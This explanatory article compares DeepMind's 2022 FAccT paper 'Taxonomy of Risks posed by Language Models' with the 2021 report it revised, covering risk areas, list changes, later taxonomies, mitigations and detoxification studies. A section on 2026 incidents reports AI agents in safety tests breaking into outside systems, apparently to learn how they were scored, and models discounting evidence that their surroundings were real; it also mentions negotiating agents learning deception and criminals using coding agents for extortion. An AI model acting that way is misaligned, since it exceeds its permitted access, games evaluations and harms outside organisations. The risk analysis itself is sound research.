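# "Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" (FAccT 2022): the paper and how it revised DeepMind's 2021 report

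## The paper, its authors and its basic distinctions

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, is a conference paper on the ethical and social harms that language models may cause. Language models are computer systems trained on very large collections of text, and they underlie chatbots and many tools for writing and translation. The paper sorts the harms into six "risk areas" and explains how each kind of harm comes about. Its twenty-three authors were all at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. The paper condenses and revises a much longer report that the same twenty-three people had published six months before, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues.

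### Publication and authorship

The paper runs to 16 pages (214–229) in the proceedings of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), an annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The fifth conference took place in Seoul and online from 21 to 24 June 2022, according to ACM FAccT. FAccT draws lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists, and Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, call it the central venue where scholars in this area meet, review one another's work and publish.

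The call for papers, on ACM FAccT's *Important Dates* page, provided for at least two reviewers per submission, with authors and reviewers anonymous to each other. FAccT (2025) reported accepting 218 of 812 submissions, though the rate in 2022 may have been different. The call allowed authors to submit work they had already posted as a technical report, so the 2021 report was no obstacle. It probably did weaken the anonymity, since a reviewer who had read the report would have recognised the paper. The call also set a length of 12 to 15 pages in a single-column manuscript format, or about 7,500 words of main content, which must be a large part of why the report was condensed.

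DeepMind released the 2021 report on 8 December 2021, a week before FAccT's deadline for abstracts and about six weeks before the deadline for full papers. Its authors had begun the work in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) announced the report alongside two technical papers in *Language modelling at scale*. One paper described Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The other described RETRO, a design in which the model looks up passages in a large text database to improve its predictions. Rae and colleagues listed failures that persisted in Gopher and the smaller models in the same family, including stereotyped bias and confident wrong answers. DeepMind was therefore building the kind of system whose risks its staff were classifying, and Gopher became one of the main sources of evidence in the 2022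 paper.

Laura Rimell is the eighteenth of the twenty-three authors in both versions. The order of some other authors changed, with Jonathan Uesato moving from fifth to second and John Mellor from second to sixth. Neither version includes a statement of who wrote what, so no passage or opinion can be attributed to Rimell alone. Her field is computational linguistics. Her publication list in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research in that field, begins in 2008 with work on parsing and continues through word and phrase meaning to language models.

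### What a language model is

In the 2022 paper, a language model is a machine learning model trained to represent a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which may be words or characters. Given any sequence, the model assigns it a probability. The standard way to build a model that generates text is to break this probability into steps, one for each token:

p(w) = p(w1) · p(w2 | w1) · … · p(wT | w1, …, wT−1)

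Here w is the whole sequence and T is its length. The term p(w2 | w1) is the probability that the second token is w2, given that the first was w1, and so on to the end. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model batches of text and adjusts the parameters to make the text in each batch more probable. The model itself produces only probabilities. To generate text, another procedure picks a next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

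Nothing in the formula refers to truth. In the 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the point with a model whose training text includes the sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". They give no numbers, but a toy model can supply them. Suppose that these two sentences are all the training text, and that the model looks only at the word just before the one it has to predict. Half the sentences start with "Leila", so p(Leila) = 0.5. "Owns" always follows "Leila" and "a" always follows "owns", so both of those steps have probability 1. After "a", the next word is "car" half the time and "cat" half the time. The probability of "Leila owns a cat" is then

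0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25

and "Leila owns a car" also comes out at 0.25. Leila may never have had a cat. The model rates the two sentences as equally likely all the same, although every sentence in its training text was true.

A large model uses far more of the preceding text and would not make this mistake so easily. But it is useful only because it can give reasonable probabilities to sentences that were not in its training text, and some of those will be false. Real training text also contains fiction, outdated facts and deliberate lies. In the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues add that a false statement such as "pigs fly" may be common in print. They also note that "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" are worded almost identically, and cite an experiment by Kassner and Schütze in which two earlier models, ELMo and BERT, failed to tell such pairs apart. The truth of other sentences,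 such as "Obama is US president", depends on the date or the speaker, and the training text often leaves that context out.

The argument is that a likely statement may still be false, not that language models must often be wrong. The same authors report that larger models do better on balance at questions of fact, and that developers can steer a model by adding training objectives other than predicting text. But in the 2021 report they warned that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it.

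### Observed and anticipated risks

The 2022 paper divides risks by the state of the evidence. An observed risk is one for which evidence already exists in language models. An anticipated risk has not yet appeared in them, but the authors think it likely enough to deserve attention, mostly because of experience with other language technologies. The privacy risks include both kinds. One observed risk is that a model will leak personal information. Researchers had found that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would reproduce phone numbers and email addresses from web pages in its training text, even without malicious prompting. One anticipated risk is that a model might work out a person's religion or sexual orientation from what the person types, even with no record of that person in its training text.

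For observed risks, the 2022 paper describes the harm, the evidence and the possible remedies. It treats anticipated risks more briefly, under a separate heading. The labels do not indicate severity, and the authors expected risks to move from anticipated to observed as evidence came in. The 2021 report uses the same two labels but discusses every risk in full and adds a standard note to each. The note describes an observed risk as a well-documented problem that needs a mitigation strategy, and an anticipated risk as one that needs more analysis of how likely the harm is and when it would occur.

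The authors do not always follow their own definition of an observed risk. They classify as observed the risk that a conversational agent (a language model that people use through dialogue) reinforces stereotypes by presenting itself as female. Much of their evidence, including a study of five products in South Korea, concerns commercial voice assistants, and they do not show that those products ran on language models as they define them. By their definition, that evidence would seem to support an anticipated risk.

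### The six risk areas

The authors identified twenty-one risks and grouped them into six areas by what they call common underlying themes. A summary table at the end of the 2022 paper lists the mechanism by which harm arises in each area. The mechanisms below follow that table, and the examples come from the body of the paper.

| Risk area | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion | The model accurately reflects unjust, toxic and oppressive speech in its training data | GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases |
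| Information Hazards | The model leaks sensitive information or infers it correctly | A model reveals a trade secret or a health diagnosis |
| Misinformation Harms | The model provides false, misleading, nonsensical or poor-quality information | A user takes a wrong dose of a medicine |
| Malicious Uses | People intentionally use the model to cause harm | A campaign generates hundreds of false texts and a person picks the best |
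| Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Direct conversation with a powerful agent deceives people or makes them vulnerable | A user credits a chatbot with empathy and relies on it where that is unsafe |
| Environmental and Socioeconomic harms | Models underpin widely used applications that benefit some groups and harm others disproportionately | Productivity tools do not reach poorer or more remote populations |

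The word "accurately" matters in the entry on discrimination because training usually aims to mirror the training text, so a model that repeats the prejudices in that text has done its task well. Better performance by that measure will not remove the harm, and may reproduce the prejudices more faithfully. Information hazards, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined for risks that come from spreading true information, also arise when the model gets something right. With misinformation, the output is wrong or poor, for the reasons that the example of Leila's cat illustrates.

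The remaining areas concern people and institutions more than the text a model produces. The same paragraph can be harmless in a novel and harmful in a fraudster's email, depending on the user's intention. The taxonomy therefore defines some areas by a property of the output and others by who uses the model or how widely, so one incident can belong to several areas. For example, a chatbot that wins a user's trust and gives bad medical advice falls under both misinformation and human-computer interaction. This overlap matters little in a list meant to help people notice risks, but it would complicate counting incidents by category.

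Some of the table's mechanisms explain more than others. The one for misinformation, providing false information, only restates the harm. The corresponding table in the 2021 report gave a more exact mechanism, which is that the model assigns high probabilities to false or poor information. For the last area, the mechanism in the 2022 table covers inequality but not carbon emissions, which the authors attribute elsewhere in the paper to the energy that large models need.

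### How the authors found the risks

In the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues describe first holding workshops and discussions among DeepMind researchers, using "horizon scanning", a technique for spotting possible problems before they appear. They then reviewed the literature to understand the risks better and check for gaps. The review covered gender studies, philosophy, political science, and technical work on safety and on testing language systems, as well as policy papers, reports by civil society groups and news articles.

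The 2021 report describes the reverse order. Its authors say they collated risks from a similar range of sources, then added more from their own experience and expertise. They mention no workshops of their own. The two descriptions may well refer to the same work, since a group can read and discuss at the same time, but they leave it unclear whether most of the list came from the literature or from the researchers' own judgement. Neither text states how many workshops took place or how the authors searched for and selected their reading, so an outside team could not repeat the exercise to check whether it would find the same risks.

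The authors offered an "initial taxonomy" in 2021 and called it merely a starting point. In 2022 they called it "comprehensive" and said that nobody had proposed a comprehensive one before, though they still expected to add to it. Their wide reading gives some support to the word "comprehensive", but the workshop participants all came from one company, even if three of the authors also had university affiliations. The authors wrote in both versions that the taxonomy would need more perspectives, and in 2022 they suggested interviews and case studies as further methods.

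### What the taxonomy leaves out

The 2022 paper covers the risks of operating language models and excludes the harms of making them, such as those involving the working conditions of people who label training data or the supply chains for computer hardware. It also formally excludes the environmental impact of training, but includes it in the discussion of energy because most of the available figures concerned training. Both the paper and the 2021 report cover only text models and exclude those that combine language with images or robotics.

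The authors also consider only the models of their day and refer readers elsewhere for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The 2021 report states this limit more explicitly, excluding any risk that depends on abilities its authors expected to be several years away. It does not cover the benefits of language models, which its authors say a full ethical evaluation would have to weigh against the risks.

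The paper covers "raw" language models, meaning models considered apart from any particular product, and this is the hardest of its boundaries to keep. A chatbot for psychotherapy, for instance, is out of scope. The authors make one exception, for general conversational agents, because the harms of human-computer interaction could not arise without a conversation. Yet the mechanism they give for socioeconomic harm depends on widely used applications, and one of their examples, the loss of customer-service jobs, would result from products that employers buy. In practice, the limit excludes detailed study of particular products but still allows harms that many products might share.

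## How the list of risks changed between 2021 and 2022

"Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" keeps all six risk areas from the 2021 report and most of the risks within them. It renames two areas, folds two risks into others, splits one risk in two and changes two labels. The table below matches the risks by subject and shortens their headings.

| Area | Risk in 2021 | Label in 2021 | Risk in 2022 | Label in 2022 |
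|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2021:** Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity. **2022:** Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Observed | Same | Observed |
| | Exclusionary norms | Observed | Same | Observed |
| | Toxic language | Observed | Hate speech and offensive language | Observed |
| | Lower performance for some languages and groups | Observed | Same | Observed |
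| Information Hazards | Leaking private information | Observed | Leaking sensitive information | Observed |
| | Correctly inferring private information | Anticipated | Correctly inferring sensitive information | Anticipated |
| | Leaking or inferring other sensitive information | Anticipated | Absorbed into the two risks above | – |
| Misinformation Harms | False or misleading information | Observed | Same | Observed |
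| | Material harm, e.g. in medicine or law | Observed | Same | Observed |
| | Leading users to unethical or illegal acts | Observed | Absorbed into material harm | – |
| Malicious Uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Anticipated | Same | **Observed** |
| | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Anticipated | Same | Anticipated |
| | Code for cyber attacks, weapons or malicious use | Anticipated | Code for cyber security threats | Anticipated |
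| | Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Same | Anticipated |
| Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Overreliance on human-like systems | Anticipated | Same | Anticipated |
| | Exploiting trust, nudging or manipulation | Anticipated | Exploiting trust to obtain private information | Anticipated |
| | (part of the risk above) | – | Nudging, deceiving or manipulating users | Anticipated |
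| | Stereotypes through implied gender or ethnicity | Observed | Same | Observed |
| **2021:** Automation, access, and environmental harms. **2022:** Environmental and Socioeconomic harms | Environmental harm from operating models | Observed | Same | Observed |
| | Inequality and job quality | Anticipated | Same | Anticipated |
| | Undermining creative economies | Anticipated | Same | Anticipated |
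| | Unequal access to benefits | Observed | Same | **Anticipated** |

In the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues do not explain any of these changes. Readers can only infer the reasons by comparing the texts.

### New names for two areas

"Hate speech" replaced "Toxicity" in the title of the first area, but the area's contents changed little. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that neither term had an agreed definition. They listed what proposed definitions often include: profanities, insults, threats, identity attacks, sexually explicit content and incitement to violence. The 2022 list is much the same but omits sexually explicit content. "Hate speech" is the narrower term, since few people would apply it to ordinary swearing. The heading for the individual risk therefore adds "offensive language", though the title of the area doesn't.

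The last area kept the same four risks under its new name. Its old title mentioned automation and access, which are two ways harm could come about, whereas "socioeconomic" describes the harm itself. The new word also fits the risk to creative work better. The concern is that a model could produce a substitute close enough to a writer's or musician's work to take its market, but different enough not to infringe copyright. That risk has little to do with access, and "automation" describes it only loosely.

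### Mergers, a split and a missing word

The 2021 list had a separate entry for sensitive information beyond personal data, including business secrets, military strategy and security flaws in software. The entry also covered true statements that could hurt the person who asked for them, such as a grave diagnosis delivered with no doctor present. In 2022 the authors replaced "private" with "sensitive" in the headings of both privacy risks and added "or security" to the one about inference. They kept leaks and inferences as separate risks, having argued in 2021 that the causes differ. A leak comes from text the model has stored, while an inference about one person can come from patterns in data about other people.

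The merger moved a sentence about models that might one day piece together a military strategy or a business secret, almost unchanged, into the discussion of leaks. The sentence begins "In the future" but now appears under the heading "Evidence" for an observed risk. A reader who relies on the labels alone would not learn that this part of the risk is still a prediction.

The 2022 paper moved the risk of leading users to unethical or illegal acts into its entry on material harm. The 2021 report had illustrated this risk with an invented exchange in which a person asks what to do about constant fights with a spouse, and the chatbot cites made-up research in favour of "physical escalation". It also cited tests in which GPT-3 had to match virtues such as honesty to descriptions of actions, and did only marginally better than chance. The 2022 paper makes the point in one sentence and cites the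 same tests. But advice to hit someone would be harmful even if it contained no false statement, so it fits an area about misinformation only if "poor" information includes bad moral advice. The 2021 report had the same problem, since it put the risk in the same area, but the problem was easier to see when the risk had its own heading.

The 2022 paper splits one of the 2021 report's human-computer interaction risks into two. The 2021 entry combined exploiting trust, nudging and manipulation, and treated nudging mainly as a way to get people to reveal private information. The 2022 paper gives that privacy risk its own entry, citing a study in which people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. The other entry covers manipulation for any purpose, citing an experiment in which two agents, trained by trial and error to negotiate in ordinary language, learned to deceive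 each other without being designed to. The split gives more prominence to the possibility that a system will mislead people in pursuit of its own objective, which was a detail in the 2021 report's discussion of privacy.

The 2022 paper dropped "weapons" from the heading on malicious code. The 2021 report had suggested that coding tools might help people write software for autonomous weapon systems as well as malware. The 2022 discussion covers only malware and the use of fake threat reports to distract security specialists, although the summary table still mentions "weaponisation or production of malicious code".

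### Twenty risks, not twenty-one

Two risks merged into others and one became two:

21 − 2 + 1 = 20

The 2022 paper lists twenty risks, but its abstract and introduction give the number as twenty-one. Counted by heading, in the order of the six areas, the 2021 report has 4, 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4 risks, for a total of 21. The 2022 paper has 4, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4, for a total of 20. An appendix to *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reprints the 2022 list, also with twenty rows. The most likely explanation is that the authors kept the old total when they rearranged the list. The error does not affect any argument in the paper, but a checklist based on it should have twenty entries.

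"Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" lists 10 observed and 10 anticipated risks, compared with 11 observed and 10 anticipated in the 2021 report. Disinformation moved from anticipated to observed, and unequal access moved from observed to anticipated. Each group also lost one entry to a merger, and the anticipated group gained one from the split.

"Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" moved disinformation to "observed" on almost the same evidence as in 2021. The 2021 report had already described a student's blog post, written with GPT-3, that reached first place on the technology forum Hacker News while few readers noticed its origin. It had also cited research in which machine-written fake news passed as human-written. The 2022 paper repeats both examples and adds one new source, a December 2021 paper on using language models for propaganda, which appears only in the summary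 table.

The changed definition may explain the new label better than the evidence does. In 2021 the authors wrote that anticipated risks needed further work to show "real-world manifestations". The 2022 definition requires only evidence in language models, so a demonstration is enough, even without a disinformation campaign. The new wording would also explain why unequal access was relabelled in the opposite direction. The 2021 evidence for it concerned technology and inequality in general, and did not measure who could use language models.

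The 2022 paper does not apply the new standard consistently. Its summary table has a column for evidence in large-scale language models, with entries for three risks that the text classifies as anticipated: exploiting users' trust, cyber security threats and unequal benefits. The table also puts the cyber security entry in the row for human-computer interaction, although the text discusses that risk under malicious uses.

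### What the MIT AI Risk Repository had to add

Slattery and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, tested the taxonomy most extensively. They set out to combine existing classifications of AI risk into one database, which they organised using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers sort their material into a published scheme and revise the scheme wherever something does not fit. They chose the 2022 taxonomy because the paper and its sister papers were among the most cited in their review, the taxonomy's categories were among the most comprehensive, and its authors had revised it over several publications.

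One researcher first sorted 100 risks from the database into the 2022 scheme. The risks that most often did not fit were failures and limitations of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition between developers or failures of governance. After revising the scheme, the researcher sorted another 100 risks and then the remaining 577. The resulting scheme had seven domains, and it now has 24 subdomains. Six domains correspond to the 2022 paper's six areas. The new seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", includes AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliable performance, systems that nobody can interpret, the welfare of AI systems, and risks from many agents interacting.

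The researchers also merged entries. Leaking and inferring private information became one subdomain, as did disinformation and surveillance. Weapons returned, in a subdomain that also covers cyberattacks and mass harm. On a rough matching, 13 of the 24 subdomains have a clear ancestor in the 2022 paper and 11 do not. The new seventh domain was also the largest, with 26% of the 1,612 risks that the database held in March 2025. The database has continued to grow. Slattery (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, counts 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative still uses seven domains and 24 subdomains on its page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

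Some of these additions do not reveal gaps in the original, because Slattery and colleagues drew on works about every kind of AI, including hypothetical systems far more general than those of 2022. A scheme for language models could hardly have covered them all. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, offers a fairer test because it draws on what developers write about the risks of their own models. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract 2,863 distinct risks from documents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models where language models are the most common kind, and then to sort those risks into both the MIT scheme and a DeepMind scheme.

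Under the MIT scheme, 37% of the developers' risks belonged to the new seventh domain, and nearly all of these concerned a lack of capability or robustness. The DeepMind scheme had no such category. Rao and colleagues report that risks without a clear place in it ended up under "representation and toxicity", even though a complaint that a model fails on long texts, for example, is not about toxicity. That category grew to more than 62% of the total.

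The result applies to the 2022 paper only with some caution. Rao and colleagues cite that paper, but they use different category names and cite a 2023 DeepMind taxonomy for the sorting. The 2022 paper also has no category for system failures. Some complaints about unreliable output could have gone in its misinformation area, which includes "nonsensical or poor quality information", but a model that stops working would not fit well in any category.

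### A hard case: the agent break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, systems in which a model acts on computers as well as producing text, broke into outside organisations' systems during safety tests. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

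"Malicious uses" seems the obvious area, but it requires a person who intends harm, and the testers wanted to measure hacking ability, not to harm anyone outside the test. The entry on code for cyber security threats describes the right skill, but it covers tools that assist a human attacker, and there was none here. Private data taken in a break-in might count as an information hazard, though that would describe a consequence of the intrusion rather than the intrusion itself. The entry on manipulation is the closest because it allows for a system that learns harmful methods in pursuit of an objective, but it requires the system to deceive a person in conversation.

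None of the six areas fits the break-ins, because "Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" mostly treats a model as a producer of text that causes harm when somebody reads it, believes it or uses it. An agent's text can be a command that a computer carries out at once, without anyone reading it first. The break-ins can fit in the MIT scheme under AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, and the Hugging Face attack can also fit under multi-agent risks.

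Such cases arguably fall outside the paper's stated scope. For longer-term safety concerns, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* refers readers to other works, including *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) by Kenton and colleagues. Kenton was also one of the taxonomy's twenty-three authors. This is a good defence against the charge of overlooking the problem, but it is less help to anyone using the taxonomy today, because developers now routinely run models as agents. The paper's reasons for making an exception for conversational agents would now also support one for agents that act.

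### Whether the anticipated risks arrived

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022) correctly predicted that criminal hacking would go from an anticipated risk to an observed one. As evidence, it cited a suggestion by the developers of an AI coding tool that such tools might make it cheaper to write malware that changes its form to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Another had used Claude to develop ransomware with features for evading detection, and sold it to other criminals. Because these crimes took place, the risk now counts as observed under both the 2022 wording and the stricter 2021 wording.

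Such cases show that the harm occurs, but not how common it is. Rao and colleagues also classified the 869 incidents that were in the AI Incident Database, which is built from news reports, in January 2025. Just over 22% involved malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of all incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence another 7%, so very few can have been cyberattacks. However, the count predates Anthropic's report, and companies do not always disclose breaches. The database also covers all kinds of AI, so the fraud figure does not establish that the fraud anticipated from language models has arrived. The example of fraud that Rao and colleagues give involved fake video, which is outside the scope of a taxonomy of text models.

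The evidence is weaker for the prediction that people would see chatbots as human-like and then rely on them unsafely. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's very large weekly user base showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. This supports the first half of the prediction, that users form bonds with these systems, but does not show that relying on a chatbot harmed anyone.

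Overreliance and loss of human agency together account for only 2% of cases in Rao and colleagues' incident data, or about 17 incidents. The true share may be higher, since a person's growing dependence on a chatbot is rarely reported in the news. Overreliance probably now counts as observed by the 2022 standard, but it is still unclear how often it leads to serious harm.

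## What the paper says about reducing the risks

Weidinger and colleagues recommended many of the same measures in the 2021 report and the 2022 paper but arranged them differently. They discussed mitigation mainly in a closing chapter of the report, whereas in the paper they discussed it alongside the individual risks.

### A new layout

The 2021 report sets out most risks under the headings "Problem" and "Examples", and opens seventeen of the twenty-one with a short exchange between a person and a chatbot. One exchange comes from a published study of GPT-3, and the authors invented the rest. In one, a person with a sudden headache and double vision asks whether this is dangerous, and the chatbot attributes the symptoms to a hangover. A footnote explains that they are symptoms of an aneurysm. In another, the chatbot fails to answer a question about dolphins in Czech but answers it well in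 English. The four environmental and economic risks have no exchange because the authors thought the format did not suit them.

The 2022 paper has no invented exchanges to illustrate the risks. Each observed risk has a paragraph headed "Evidence" and another on mitigation, and the summary table has a column for each. This suits developers who already accept that a risk is real and want to know what to do about it, but newcomers lose the examples that were the easiest introduction to the subject.

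The paper has no separate mitigation paragraphs for anticipated risks, which make up half the list, but the introductions to the risk areas suggest mitigations for some of them. For example, developers can restrict access to prevent malicious use, or filter out statements in which a chatbot refers to itself as if it were a person. The paper also leaves out some earlier advice. For example, the 2021 report suggested preventing models from making certain inferences about people's private lives, but the 2022 paper has no specific remedy for that risk.

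### The main measures

Several measures concern the training text, which a model learns to imitate. Curation means choosing the text deliberately instead of using whatever is on the web. Documentation, such as "datasheets", records which groups and viewpoints a dataset represents and which it lacks. Weidinger and colleagues note that the largest datasets are too big to curate by hand and call for partly automated methods.

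Sometimes suitable data does not exist. The 2021 report, but not the 2022 paper, gives the example of a program Amazon tried to build to rank job applicants. The program learned a bias against women from the company's past hiring. Engineers stopped it from marking down applications for the word "women", but the bias persisted. They had too few records of successful female applicants to correct it, and Amazon dropped the project.

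Filtering removes offensive text from the training data or the model's output. It usually relies on a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be offensive. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on selected examples. Developers can use it to teach a model to explain that beauty is subjective when asked what makes a person beautiful, instead of describing a conventional ideal.

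With retrieval, a language model searches a separate collection of documents for relevant passages. Editors can correct or update the collection without retraining the model. "Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" recommends retrieval in three risk areas. Retrieval can help a system keep up with changing social norms, support its factual statements and reduce the size of the model, which saves energy. The paper also cites WebGPT, a model that searches the web and gives references so that readers can check its answers.

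The main defence against malicious use is to limit who can use a model and monitor what they do with it. Developers can also try to detect machine-written text. One study found that Grover, a model that could write fake news, was also the best detector of its own output. But detection does not reveal the user's intent, and finding that out may invade their privacy.

Developers can make a model return no answer on sensitive subjects such as medicine. The 2021 report includes a warning, omitted from the 2022 paper, that a system that gives no answer about the Holocaust but will discuss the Cultural Revolution could contribute to the loss of shared historical knowledge. Product design can also help. For instance, designers can avoid presenting assistants as inherently female by offering a voice with no obvious gender or a choice of several voices.

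Measures to reduce environmental harm include pruning, which removes less useful parts of a model, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Weidinger and colleagues warn that these efficiency gains may lead to Jevons' paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption. For example, if a developer halves the energy used per training run but does three times as many runs, total energy use rises by 50%. The researchers therefore also recommend sustainable energy and better carbon pricing.

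### What the authors cut

The closing chapter of the 2021 report traces the risks to six points of origin. The table below summarises them and the responses the authors discuss.

| Point of origin | Example of harm | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | The model repeats prejudice or insults | Curate the data, fine-tune the model or filter its output |
| Robustness of the model | The model leaks private information | Use differential privacy during training |
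| Structure of the model and its training | The model produces falsehoods | No specific response at this point in the report |
| Cost of computing | Training and use consume energy | Reconsider the model's size, training and scale of use |
| Intentional use | People use the model for fraud or surveillance | Restrict access, regulate or reject the application |
| Access to applications | Some groups benefit less | Consider which languages and users the design serves |

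"Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" added that the point where a risk originates is not always the best place to address it, because a later measure may be more practical. The paper also recommended combining measures. To prevent leaks, for example, a developer can remove private data from the training text, apply differential privacy during training and restrict access afterwards.

The "Mechanism" column in the 2022 paper preserves some of this analysis, tracing discrimination to the training data and malicious use to people's intentions. But leaks and inferences share a single entry, although they need different remedies. Differential privacy can limit leaks but does not stop inferences drawn from other people's data.

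The 2022 paper also omits the 2021 report's list of seven kinds of mitigation: public policy, participatory projects, technical research, research on ethics and evaluation, operational decisions such as limiting a release, research management, and product design. Its discussion mentions several of these in one sentence. The new table column is headed "Technical mitigation approaches", although it includes restrictions on access and the choice of an assistant's voice. The paper also drops the 2021 report's clearer distinction between problems that a product designer can fix alone, such as a submissive female persona, and problems such as misinformation that also require action by policymakers and civil society.

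The 2021 report had a separate discussion of explainability, the ability to work out why a model produced a particular output. It argued that someone who suffers discrimination by an opaque system cannot get the reasons needed to challenge it. Opacity can also hide faults from developers and lead users to overestimate a model, while tracing a harmful output to its cause may show how to prevent it. The 2022 paper drops this discussion and makes only brief remarks about explainability, mainly in relation to fairness. This is a more serious loss than the list of seven, because without some explanation developers may not know which remedy to choose.

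### How removing toxic language can backfire

Both versions advise developers to address risks together, because reducing one can increase another. Their main example is toxic language, for which they cite the same two studies.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested three methods of making a model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic, separately and in combination. Five of the study's ten authors also worked on the taxonomy. The first method removed documents from the training data if a classifier, Perspective API, gave them a high toxicity score. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents. The second method generated up to four continuations of a prompt and used the first that a different classifier rated as safe, or the least toxic of the four if none was. The third adjusted the model's internal calculations during writing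 to steer it away from toxic text.

The researchers then generated 25 continuations for each prompt. The table shows how often Perspective API rated at least one of them as more likely toxic than not.

| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Strictest filtering of training data | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| All three methods, with strictest filtering | 8% | 1% | 0% |

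Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the texts that still scored high for toxicity to be harmless. Many of these harmless texts mentioned a social group. Among the strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text. The strictest filtering reduced its accuracy on a language prediction test from 50.1% to 34.9%. The team also measured loss, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the words that occur. Before filtering, loss was almost the same on text about female and male actors, at 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised it more on text about the actresses. It also raised loss more on tweets in African-American English than on those in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, although the model was already worse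 at African-American English before filtering.

In this study, Perspective API rated the detoxified models' output as more toxic when prompts were in African-American English, but human raters found similar, low toxicity for both dialects. The 2021 report cites the study for the claim that detoxification works less well for marginalised groups. The study supports that claim if working well includes handling these groups' language well, but its human ratings do not support it for toxicity alone. Those ratings covered only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect, so they could have missed a small difference.

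Loss can also hide bias. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token by at most

−ln(ε) / n

where n is the number of tokens in the text. Suppose that a filter accepts only 1% of texts about women, and that each text has 100 tokens. The loss on those texts can rise by no more than about 0.046 per token, even though the filter blocks nearly all of them. A small change in loss is therefore no proof that a filter is fair.

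Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four detoxification methods on a version of GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The method that steers a model's internal calculations multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-Aligned English, but by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. Without detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. With another method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

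The researchers also asked crowdworkers to compare the detoxified models' continuations of 100 prompts with the original model's. The detoxified models were less toxic, but they wrote worse continuations for prompts in African-American English and more often changed the subject.

Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the examples used to train toxicity classifiers. People who label comments often misjudge African-American English because they do not know the dialect. Much abuse also mentions minority groups by name, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of toxicity. Detoxification then steers the model away from harmless text by or about these groups.

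The two studies are good evidence for the advice to treat risks together. A team that tracked only toxicity scores would have counted the strictest filtering as a success and missed that it worsened another risk in the same area, lower performance for some social groups. But both teams studied small models and early methods, so their numbers are weak evidence of how large the problem is in current systems. Welbl and colleagues thought less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off.

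Newer methods can make detoxification easier to reuse. In *UniDetox* (2025), text generated with GPT-2 XL reduced toxicity in three larger models without separate tuning for each. However, any bias in that text could also spread to every model trained on it.

### Whether larger models are more truthful

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues cited research by Lin and colleagues in which larger models were worse at avoiding false claims. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues reported that larger models were better on balance at answering factual questions but still unreliable, especially on common misconceptions.

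Both findings can be true, because a larger model can learn more facts, which helps with ordinary questions, but can also learn popular errors more thoroughly. The 2022 paper is less consistent about what developers should do. The introduction to its misinformation area lists "increasing model size" as a mitigation, but the discussion that follows says that size alone will probably not solve the problem. The summary table does not mention size.

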